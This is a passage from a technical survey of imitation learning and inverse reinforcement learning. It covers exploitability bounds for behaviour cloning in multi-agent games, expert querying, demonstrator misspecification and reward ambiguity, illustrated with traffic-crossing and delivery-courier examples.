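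Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that, in general, this gap prevents a learner from recovering an equilibrium from the recordings alone. In their three-state example, the second player chooses between a state worth nothing to either player and one in which the two play a guessing game that favours the first. An expert second player avoids the guessing game, so the recordings don't show how the first player should play it. The second player can then enter the game and beat a copy of the first player trained on the recordings, although the same move would lose against the expert first player.

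The condition that matters is therefore coverage of every state that a player could reach with a best response to any policy whatsoever, including a bad copy. Freihaut and colleagues express it as a ratio:

$$C_{\max}=\max\;\frac{\text{how often such a best response reaches a state when the other player is the expert}}{\text{how often that state appears in the recordings}}$$

The maximum is over states, time steps, best responses and both players. If a car creeps over the line in one of every 1,000 recorded crossings, while a persistent creeper would do so in half of them, the ratio for that situation is 500. If no car creeps in the recordings, the ratio is infinite. When the ratio is infinite, for any method that uses only recordings, there is a game of $H$ steps in which the method's Nash gap stays at or above $(H-1)/60$ on average, however much data it has.

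When $C_{\max}$ is finite, every such method needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings in the worst case to reduce the Nash gap to $\varepsilon$. Behaviour cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by factors for the size of the game. Both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerated gap requires about four times as many recordings. Behaviour cloning is rate-optimal because no other such method can improve on that growth.

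A rate-optimal method can still need a lot of data. If creeping becomes ten times rarer in the recordings, the lower bound on the data needed rises tenfold, and the amount that guarantees cloning will work rises a hundredfold. A designer will rarely know the ratio, which Freihaut and colleagues find hard to calculate even for a small grid.

### Asking the expert

If the designer can ask the expert what to do in chosen situations, the recordings don't need to cover those situations. With DAgger, the designer of a single robot asks about states that the robot itself reaches. With several agents, the designer also has to ask about states that would arise if another agent deviated.

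Tang and colleagues' algorithm, BLADES, does this for every possible deviation. The number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, and with only ten states and two actions, each agent already has more than a million. In their first paper, Freihaut and colleagues avoid this growth with an algorithm that repeatedly looks for states where the copy and the expert disagree most. The number of queries needed for its guarantee grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the tolerated gap multiplies the queries by 256.

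Their second paper reduces this growth to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with an algorithm called MAIL-WARM. First, one player follows the expert while the other ignores the game's payoffs and learns to reach each state at each time step. The algorithm then runs these exploring policies, records how the expert responds, and applies behaviour cloning to the new recordings. It repeats this with the roles swapped. The bound on the number of queries still grows with the seventh power of the game's length, so the guarantee alone does not make the method practical for long games.

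Freihaut and colleagues ran a test on a 3-by-3 grid where two players race to a corner. The exploitability of behaviour cloning stayed constant however many recordings they added. Both query algorithms reduced exploitability, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than the earlier algorithm.

These results treat every state as unrelated to every other, but a car creeping over the line looks much like one that has stopped slightly too far forward. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that such similarities can make up for states missing from the recordings. They describe each state and action by a list of features and measure coverage in terms of those features. On the same grid, cloning failed with a separate feature for every state and action, and with a smaller set based on similarities between states. It succeeded with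 features from a linear neural network. The failed policies fitted the recordings perfectly, so the designer could not have detected the failure from the training error.

They also tested a version with neural networks that queries the expert. In noughts and crosses it reduced exploitability, whereas plain cloning did not. In Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win, they had each copy play first against opponents of decreasing strength:

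| Opponent | Wins with queries | Wins with plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the copy | 21% | 0% |
| Perfect solver with noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Querying the expert helps against every opponent, but a copy that wins only 21% of games it could always win is still highly exploitable. The expert was a program that solves both games perfectly and can answer any number of questions. Human drivers would answer far fewer, and what they say they would do in an unfamiliar situation might not match what they would actually do.

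### Estimating exploitability from the copying error

A designer can measure how closely a copy matches the recordings and would like to infer from this how exploitable the copy is. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that a perfect match is enough if the expert visits every state and the copy reproduces how often each combination of state and joint action occurs. Dropping either condition breaks the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the expert and the copy each control two cooperating players, who visit three states equally often in both cases. The expert earns an average of 2/3 of a point per step, while the copy loses a full point because it makes the same moves between states with the wrong actions. A long-run distribution over states is therefore too weak to specify an equilibrium, even when it covers every state.

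When the match is imperfect, even the best case is hard to calculate. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding the lowest exploitability compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the designer knows the whole game. Computer scientists believe that no efficient general algorithm exists for finding a Nash equilibrium.

There is a usable upper bound if each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do. With $n$ players, payoffs between −1 and 1 per step and a discount factor $\gamma$,

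$$\text{exploitability}\;\le\;\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the average difference between the copied and the recorded action probabilities, added up over the actions, for the worst-copied player. For two players and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $40{,}000\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$. No player can gain more than 200 points in such a game anyway, so the bound is informative only for errors below 0.005. With two actions, that means copying each probability to within a quarter of a percentage point.

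The crossing has no dominant strategy, because going is good only if the other driver yields. The best response also changes abruptly, from always going to never going, when the other driver's chance of going rises above one in six. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for how far the best response can move after a small copying error. At a single crossing the jump matters little, since always going against a driver who goes 16% of the time earns only 0.08 points. In a longer game, the jump can take the players to states where the copy is badly wrong. Bergerault and colleagues suggest rewarding players for varied actions, which makes best responses change more gradually.

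Large populations have similar problems. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies *mean-field* games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. An agent in such a game can earn high rewards and still be far from equilibrium. The paper's bound on exploitability grows exponentially with the length of the game for the behaviour-cloning error, but only polynomially for an adversarial measure of the mismatch. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that cloning performs worse in practice.

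### How much optimality is left

An equilibrium does not have to be the best joint outcome. For example, a traffic light is still worth obeying if it shows red to both drivers in up to five of every seven meetings, even though each driver then earns as little as 2/7 of a point instead of 1.

Specifying behaviour by an equilibrium still assumes that each agent responds well to the others under its own payoffs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) derives correlated equilibrium from this assumption, showing that the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium if all players maximise expected utility, share a common prior and have common knowledge of each other's rationality. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) instead derives it from the requirement that the players' joint behaviour leave an outside observer no opportunity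 for a riskless profit. This weakens the common-prior assumption, but it still requires the players to be consistent in a way that people often aren't.

In one respect, assuming an equilibrium is more demanding than assuming a single optimal demonstrator, because each driver must also predict the others correctly. The regret gap compares the copy with the recorded drivers whether or not they were in equilibrium, so a designer can require only that no driver has more reason to disobey under the copy than the recorded drivers had.

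This comparison becomes less useful when the demonstrators make mistakes. Suppose the recorded drivers run 2% of red lights by accident. Each could then gain 10 points over 100 crossings by being more careful, so the recordings already have a regret of 10. A copy that never runs a red light but lets a driver gain 10 points by creeping would have a regret gap of zero, because the measure doesn't distinguish losses from accidents from opportunities that a driver will exploit.

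Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods for learning from several imperfect demonstrators and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a poor fit for human behaviour. It requires that agents always act rationally and provides no way to choose among several equilibria. Bergerson recommends more general concepts, including correlated equilibrium and a logistic equilibrium in which, as in the logit form, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

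Mistakes can help a designer, because they put deviations into the recordings. In the logit form with $\lambda=1$ and two actions, players make a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1 point 27% of the time, but one that lowers it by 10 points only about once in 22,000 choices. Recordings of such drivers would show many cars creeping over the line for a 1-point penalty, along with the other drivers' responses, but hardly any cars driving into moving traffic.

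The main weakness of quantal response equilibrium is its flexibility. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further restrictions on the errors it can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game, which would make it useless as a specification. The book chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replies that a "regular" version, in which better actions are always more likely, does restrict the data. At the crossing without a light, two drivers who behave alike must then go between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. If they went less than 1/6 of the time, going would be the better action and they would have to choose it more than half the time. Drivers who each went 60% of the time would also contradict the model.

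Even this version assumes that mistakes are random. Bergerson distinguishes such noise from bias, which pushes decisions consistently in one direction. Suppose recorded drivers go on two of every seven occasions. They may be noisy, with $\lambda\approx0.64$, or they may choose without noise but believe that a collision loses them 5 points when it actually loses them 10. The recordings fit both explanations equally well, but only the noisy drivers would become safer if they chose more carefully.

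A designer can also protect the agents from each other's mistakes without modeling why those mistakes happen. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026), each agent assumes that the others may depart from their planned control inputs by a limited total amount. It calculates its worst-case distance from them within that limit, and the agents then look for an equilibrium under these more cautious costs. The limit has to suit the task, as the radius does in DR-FREE. A driver with a green light who allows for a 2% chance that the other will run the red still has an expected payoff of 1.76 from going. If both drivers allow for a 20% chance, the expected payoff falls to −0.4, so they wait at every green light.

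## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded behaviour, so it needs a rule that gives the policy a person with a particular reward would follow. If recorded drivers go on two of every seven occasions, they may be making random mistakes or may be wrong about how bad a collision would be. The same kind of ambiguity arises with a single demonstrator.

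Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the inference as follows. The algorithm assumes a rule $f$, observes a policy $\pi$, and settles on a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=\pi$. If the demonstrator has the reward $R^*$ and follows a different rule $g$, then

$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

and $R_h$ can be very different from $R^*$. This may not matter to a designer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour. It does matter if the robot should pursue the demonstrator's goals without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes.

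### Three behavioural rules

Most algorithms use one of three rules. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

| Rule | The demonstrator's policy |
|---|---|
| Optimality | $\pi(a\mid s)>0$ only if $a$ maximises $Q^*(s,a)$ |
| Boltzmann rationality | $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ |
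| Maximum causal entropy | $\pi$ maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\big]$ |

Here $\beta$ is the demonstrator's precision, like $\lambda$ in the logit form, $H$ is the entropy of the choice in a state, and $\alpha$ is how much the demonstrator values varied actions.

Take the courier who drives fast on 80% of dry-floor runs and 10% of wet-floor runs, and assume again that only fast runs slip. Let a slow run score 0 and a fast run score $f$, and let each slip cost $c$. With $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann rule gives

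$$f-0.05c=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx1.39,\qquad f-0.40c=\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx-2.20$$

so $f\approx1.90$ and $c\approx10.2$. By this reading, the courier likes speed but would give up five fast runs to avoid one slip. Maximum causal entropy with $\alpha=1$ gives the same answer, because each run is a single choice with nothing after it. Under the optimality rule, only $f=c=0$ fits both mixtures, so the courier seems not to care about speed or slips.

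The Boltzmann and causal entropy rules differ when a choice affects later options. Suppose the courier can take a corridor with a single route, worth 1 point, or a hall with ten routes, each worth nothing. With $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann courier takes the corridor 73% of the time. A causal entropy courier with $\alpha=1$ takes it only 21% of the time, because the choice among ten routes adds $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the value of the hall. A designer who applied the Boltzmann rule to the second courier would conclude that the corridor is worth 1.3 points less than the hall, although it is actually worth 1 point more.

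### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Many rewards fit the recordings even if the designer has the right rule and unlimited data. Suppose a courier can go from the depot to a ward directly or via a charging station, and $\gamma=0.9$.

| | Depot to charger | Charger to ward | Depot to ward | Value of charger route, $\gamma=0.9$ | Value of charger route, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
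| Reward A | 0 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.65 |
| Reward B | 36 | −33 | 5 | 6.3 | 4.65 |

Reward B pays the courier handsomely for visiting the charger and takes the money back on the way out. With $\gamma=0.9$, the charger route is worth 6.3 under both rewards, so all three rules predict the same behaviour. This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

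$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the table, $\Phi$ is 40 at the charger and 0 elsewhere.

Reward can also move between the possible outcomes of one action. If a clean fast run earns 1 point and a slip loses 10, a fast run on the dry floor earns 0.45 on average. Dry-floor recordings would look the same for a courier who earns 0.45 whether or not there is a slip. Finally, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged.

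Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. These ambiguities are therefore harmless in the environment where the designer recorded the courier, but they can do harm elsewhere. On the wet floor, for example, a fast run loses 3.4 points on average under the reward that penalises slips and earns 0.45 under the other.

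The optimality rule leaves a more serious ambiguity. If a fast run is worth 1 point and a courier never drives fast on the wet floor, the penalty for a slip could be 5 points or 5,000. Both rewards give the same best policy, but they imply different levels of acceptable risk when that policy is unavailable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, proposed selecting a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats every alternative by a margin. This can make the answer unique, but the recordings don't support that reward over the others.

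### How much error each rule tolerates

Skalse and Abate prove how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They judge reliability by two separate standards, whether the reward has the right optimal policies and whether it ranks all policies in the right order.

| Rule the algorithm assumes | Guarantees the right optimal policies for | Guarantees the right ranking for |
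|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only demonstrators who take every optimal action and no others | Nobody |
| Boltzmann | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Boltzmann demonstrators with any precision |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Causal entropy demonstrators with any weight $\alpha$ |

The optimality rule tolerates no misspecification. If a courier chooses the wrong speed once in 1,000 runs, the rule counts that speed as optimal. If two speeds are equally good and the courier always picks the same one, the rule counts the other as worse.

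Suppose a courier picks the better speed on 80% of runs regardless of the stakes. Driving fast is better by 0.1 points on the dry floor, and driving slowly is better by 100 points on the wet one. Inference with the Boltzmann rule identifies the better speed on each floor but gives a gap of 1.39 points on both. If half the runs are on each floor, always driving fast and always driving slowly get the same inferred score, although always driving fast actually scores about 50 points lower per run on average.

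Assuming the wrong precision does little harm because it only rescales the inferred reward. If demonstrators follow the causal entropy rule and are twice as precise as the algorithm assumes, the inferred reward is twice as large (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

These results assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that data is unlimited. They also assume that the algorithm's rule could have produced the observed policy, though Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would not need this condition. Their notion of equivalence is exact, so a tiny error in the ranking counts the same as a complete reversal.

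Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies in the same order, at about 0.5 they are nearly unrelated, and at 1 they rank policies in the opposite order. If an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee that the distance between the reward it learns and the true one is below 0.5.

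The table of routes shows why. Suppose the courier has reward A and a discount factor of 0.95, so it goes via the charger. An algorithm that uses the optimality rule and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 may infer reward B. At the courier's real discount factor, reward B favours the direct route, which is the opposite of the courier's preference.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of wrong transition probabilities with a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal move. If the algorithm assumes the grid isn't slippery, the first reward encourages going right and the second discourages it.

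Both theorems assume that the rule ignores the corresponding harmless change, as all three rules do, and that the reward could be any function of state, action and next state. The theorem on discount factors also assumes that actions have some effect on what happens next.

Another theorem shows that if the policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does under the Boltzmann and causal entropy rules, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose driving fast is 0.01 points better than driving slowly. With $\beta=1$, the courier drives fast on 50.25% of runs, compared with 49.75% if driving fast were 0.01 points worse. The designer would need about 160,000 runs to be reasonably confident that the true figure is above 50%. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding 10 points to every action makes the reward large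 without changing any preference.

Such a reversal seems to do little harm if the courier is almost indifferent. But a courier who gains a full point by driving fast and chooses with $\beta=0.01$ would produce the same record, and the loss from the mistake would be 100 times as large.

### How likely the worst cases are

These are all worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Some of the bad pairs are far-fetched. To reverse the preference between routes, $\Phi$ has to exceed 33 at the charger when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.95, and 1,300 when they are 0.9 and 0.901. Few designers would take the reward in the second case seriously.

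Restricting the form of the reward can therefore help a lot. Suppose the designer knows that only speed and slips matter, but the courier believes that the wet floor causes slips on 30% of fast runs instead of 40%. The courier's true reward then has $f\approx2.10$ and $c\approx14.3$, while the designer infers $f\approx1.90$ and $c\approx10.2$. This error is moderate, but on the damp floor, where 15% of fast runs slip, it is just enough to make the robot prefer driving fast when the courier's true reward slightly favours driving slowly. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions on the reward may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies those restrictions.

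In experiments with several models of human bias, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### A demonstrator who avoids a gamble

The RiskyPath task shows how a wrong rule can mislead a widely used method. It comes from *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of simple tasks that each check for one kind of failure. The agent can reach a goal through a safe middle state or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a trap. Each step at the goal earns 1 point, each step in the trap loses 100, and the agent can't leave either. Over five states, including the start, the safe path earns 3 points. The shortcut earns 4 or loses 400,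 an average of −198, so a sensible demonstrator never takes it.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the predecessor of the causal version, gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. When chance plays a part, the method also multiplies by the probability of the chance events. It therefore values the shortcut at

$$\ln\!\big(\tfrac12 e^{4}+\tfrac12 e^{-400}\big)\approx3.3$$

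which is more than the 3 points for the safe path. The unlucky outcome has almost no influence, as if the demonstrator could choose to be lucky. Maximum causal entropy averages over the outcomes before applying the exponential, so it values the shortcut at −198.

Under the older rule, a person with the true reward should prefer the gamble, so the algorithm must distort the reward to explain why the demonstrator avoids it. If the reward depends only on the state, even the best fit predicts the shortcut on 39% of runs. A robot that followed this prediction would lose about 76 points per run.

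Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times. They trained the ones that learn from demonstrations on recordings of an optimal demonstrator. As they expected, maximum entropy did poorly and maximum causal entropy did well. Behaviour cloning and the other methods trained on these recordings avoided this failure because they use single actions instead of whole trajectories. The demonstrator made no mistakes, so the failure came entirely from the maximum entropy rule.

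### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

A designer might try to avoid choosing a rule by inferring it from the recordings along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They represent a person by a reward and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Several pairs can explain everything a courier does:

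| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Likes speed, dislikes slips | Somewhat careless |
| Dislikes speed, likes slips | The same planner applied to the negated reward |
| Zero for everything | Does what the courier does, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

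The last three pairs are degenerate. They present the courier as having no goals, as always right, and as always wrong. Recording the courier in more environments doesn't rule out any pair, because each can account for the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that any policy a robot follows will, under some reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any policy and reward.

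Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that explains the courier yields the courier's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are among the simplest explanations, and a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't rule out the courier who likes slips, because negating a planner and a reward takes only a few lines too.

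This part of the argument is proved, but the proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language in which those operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest code, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that the sensible pair has to specify the size of every human bias, and that people from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, judge the same behaviour differently.

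The argument matters little if the designer only wants the robot to imitate the courier. A robot that maximises the reward for doing what the courier does will copy the courier, which is all that behaviour cloning would achieve. But the argument rules out learning from behaviour alone which of the courier's actions were mistakes.

More data of the same kind can't solve the problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce identical records but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records picks each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions add up to at most one, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Direct statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can tell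 the two worlds apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that the designer has to supply some normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

### Learning the demonstrator's biases

One remedy is to observe people whose goals the designer already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The network then predicts rewards from new behaviour without an explicit model of planning. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, so a pointing gesture can work as well as a demonstration.

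With enough data and under standard assumptions, the method provably makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour. It scored near the maximum on an existing benchmark of biased demonstrators and did well on simulated robot tasks with arbitrarily bad demonstrations.

Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and use known rewards to supply the missing assumption. The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way during training as they do when the system is in use. A network trained on couriers paid per parcel might infer the wrong reward from the haste of couriers paid by the hour. The designer also needs tasks where the true reward is known, which are easy to find in a simulator but much harder when people pursue their own goals.

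Other researchers build a particular bias into the rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. They train several policies with different planning depths on one shared reward, then fit a network that sets each policy's weight in each state.

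Kim and colleagues tested the method on held-out episodes of people playing simulated tasks. It predicted the players' exact actions 64.7% of the time in a road-crossing task and 71.8% in a highway-overtaking task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard AIRL, which assumes people plan over the whole future. The shared reward was consistent with the one AIRL had learned, so the gain seems to come mainly from a better model of planning. Kim and colleagues state that inferring a reward still requires an assumption about how people plan.

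People may also still be learning the task during the recordings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, such a learner's behaviour shows only the preferred action in each state, not how much worse the other actions are. The error in the whole reward can be bounded if the learner is assumed to be Boltzmann rational, but that assumption requires the learner to know the exact value of every action, which is implausible for someone still learning.

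### Using several kinds of feedback

Asking people can provide information that their behaviour lacks. In another DERAIL task, the demonstrator starts at the top of a small tree of choices and always goes right to the best outcome, while the robot has to start on the left branch. The demonstrations contain no information about the two outcomes on the left, and every method that relied on demonstrations failed. Some did worse than random because they had learned to reward the demonstrator's action itself. A method that learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories solved the task easily.

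*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines ordinary demonstrations with targeted ones. If a courier's ordinary runs suggest little attention to noise near the wards, the robot can ask for more runs in which the courier concentrates on noise. The algorithm uses the same reward for both sets of runs but assigns each feature its own precision. In the targeted runs, precision is high for noise and low for the other features. This prevents the algorithm from concluding that the courier doesn't care about a feature just because the courier wasn't paying attention to it.

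The method still assumes that people pay attention to what the robot asks them to. The robot also needs a behavioural rule to interpret their answers to questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so taking every answer literally would be a mistake like assuming that people act optimally.

### Keeping a set of rewards

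Instead of choosing one reward, a designer can keep every reward that is consistent with the recordings. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. The designer declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible performance, and keeps the rewards $r$ that satisfy

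$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for every } k$$

Here $d_k$ is how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, and the maximum is over everything possible in the environment. The rewards are non-negative and add up to one, which fixes their scale.

Suppose a courier drives fast on 80% of runs and falls short of the optimal expected reward by at most 0.1. The reward for driving fast minus the reward for driving slowly must then be between −0.125 and 0.5. Adding a second courier, who drives fast on 95% of runs and falls short by at most 0.01, narrows the range to between −0.01 and 0.2. Each added demonstrator can narrow the range but never widen it.

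Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how badly the true optimal policy can do under any reward left in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared bound is tight enough to exclude it, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. They also construct cases where maximum entropy and ranking-based methods remain wrong by a fixed amount, however small the first bound is. Their experiments on a grid and in training language models agree with the theory.

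The guarantees assume that the declared bounds are correct. If driving slowly is really better by 0.3, the first courier falls short by 0.24, and a declared bound of 0.1 excludes the true reward. The remaining set isn't empty, so the designer gets no warning. Declaring the bounds also means judging how irrational each person is, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption can't come from observation.

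The robot eventually has to act on the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, even though that set always includes a reward that values everything equally. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of choosing. Picking any reward from the set is often too optimistic, while preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prefer to average over a bounded part of the set, and they derive a formula for the average reward. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally would make some policies more likely to be optimal than others, so they choose weights that don't favour any policy before the demonstrator has acted.

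## Choosing between a behaviour model and an inferred reward

Inferring a reward always requires assumptions that copying the demonstrator doesn't. These assumptions are worth making only if the reward lets the agent do something a behaviour model can't, such as plan in a changed environment or avoid the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Two routes to a ward

Suppose a courier can reach a ward by two routes and takes route A on 70 of 100 trips. A behaviour model fitted to these trips keeps the 70/30 split. The Boltzmann rule explains the same split by a difference in reward:

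$$R(A)-R(B)=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

The reward inferred from the courier's choices is higher for route A than for route B, by 0.85 if the designer assumes a precision of $\beta=1$ and by 0.42 if $\beta=2$. An agent that maximises either reward takes route A every time. That is an improvement if the courier took route B out of absent-mindedness. But if the courier took it to leave the lift on route A free for patients, a fleet of maximising robots will block the lift.

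The choice of $\beta$ matters once the designer adds a penalty of their own. If the designer subtracts 0.6 points from route A for noise, route A is still better by 0.25 under $\beta=1$, but worse by 0.18 under $\beta=2$.

To predict behaviour in a new situation, the designer also has to specify what the reward depends on. Suppose route A is five minutes faster and the designer attributes the whole difference in reward to time, which makes a minute worth 0.17 points with $\beta=1$. Roadworks then make route A three minutes slower than route B. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the courier will now take route A on 38% of trips, while a maximising agent would switch to route B. The behaviour model still predicts route A on 70% of trips. But if the courier preferred route A for its smooth floor, the behaviour model may predict better.

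### How much data each needs

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) shows that behaviour cloning is easier than inferring a reward. Any solution to the paper's reward problem also minimises the cloning loss, but a cloning solution may not solve the reward problem. The reward must also satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to its immediate reward and the value of what follows. Designers can recover such a reward from recordings only in states the demonstrator visits, and only if they already know the reward of one action in each state. Kang and colleagues consider cloning more efficient for designers who only want to imitate the demonstrator.

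Until recently, the guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning also improved more slowly with data. With $n$ recordings, the error bound shrank as $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing it tenfold took 100 times as many recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate of $1/n$, which needs only ten times as many. The error is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and the learned one, with the demonstrator first. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the agent also receives a bonus for varied actions. If no such reward fits the demonstrator exactly, the rate applies only to the part of the error that more data can remove.

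When actions have predictable effects and each method can represent the demonstrator exactly, the error from inferring a reward shrinks as $d/n$, the same rate as for behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the rate for cloning, where $d$ is the number of features in the policy.

The choice therefore depends on which description is shorter. On a map with 500 junctions and three exits at each, a policy without further structure has 1,000 free probabilities, while a reward based on time, distance and noise has three weights. However, a courier who turns left at 70% of junctions out of habit has a policy with one parameter, and there may be no weighting of those three features that explains it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend cloning in such cases.

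The comparison leaves out computing time, and inverse reinforcement learning has to plan repeatedly in a known or simulated environment. That environment also lets the designer train on states the learner itself reaches, which reduces compounding error, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains. When chance affects what happens next, the two rates can differ. The paper contains no experiments.

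It does contain an identity that shows where the advantage of a reward comes from. If an agent takes the logarithm of the behaviour model as its reward and maximises that reward plus the entropy of its actions, it reproduces the 70/30 split, as with the delivery robot's 80%. It does so in any environment, including one with roadworks, because every state has a value of zero under this reward and the agent has no reason to steer towards any particular state. So converting behaviour into a reward gains nothing by itself. The agent adapts to roadworks only if the designer restricts the reward to something like travel time.

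### When a reward transfers to a new environment

Lazzati and Metelli note that inverse reinforcement learning handles new environments by assuming that the expert has a reward that would produce the desired behaviour when used for planning there. Even if such a reward exists, recordings from one environment are consistent with many candidate rewards. Some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, are harmless in the environment where the designer made the recordings but harmful in others. Recordings from another environment can reveal these changes if the expert has the same reward in both.

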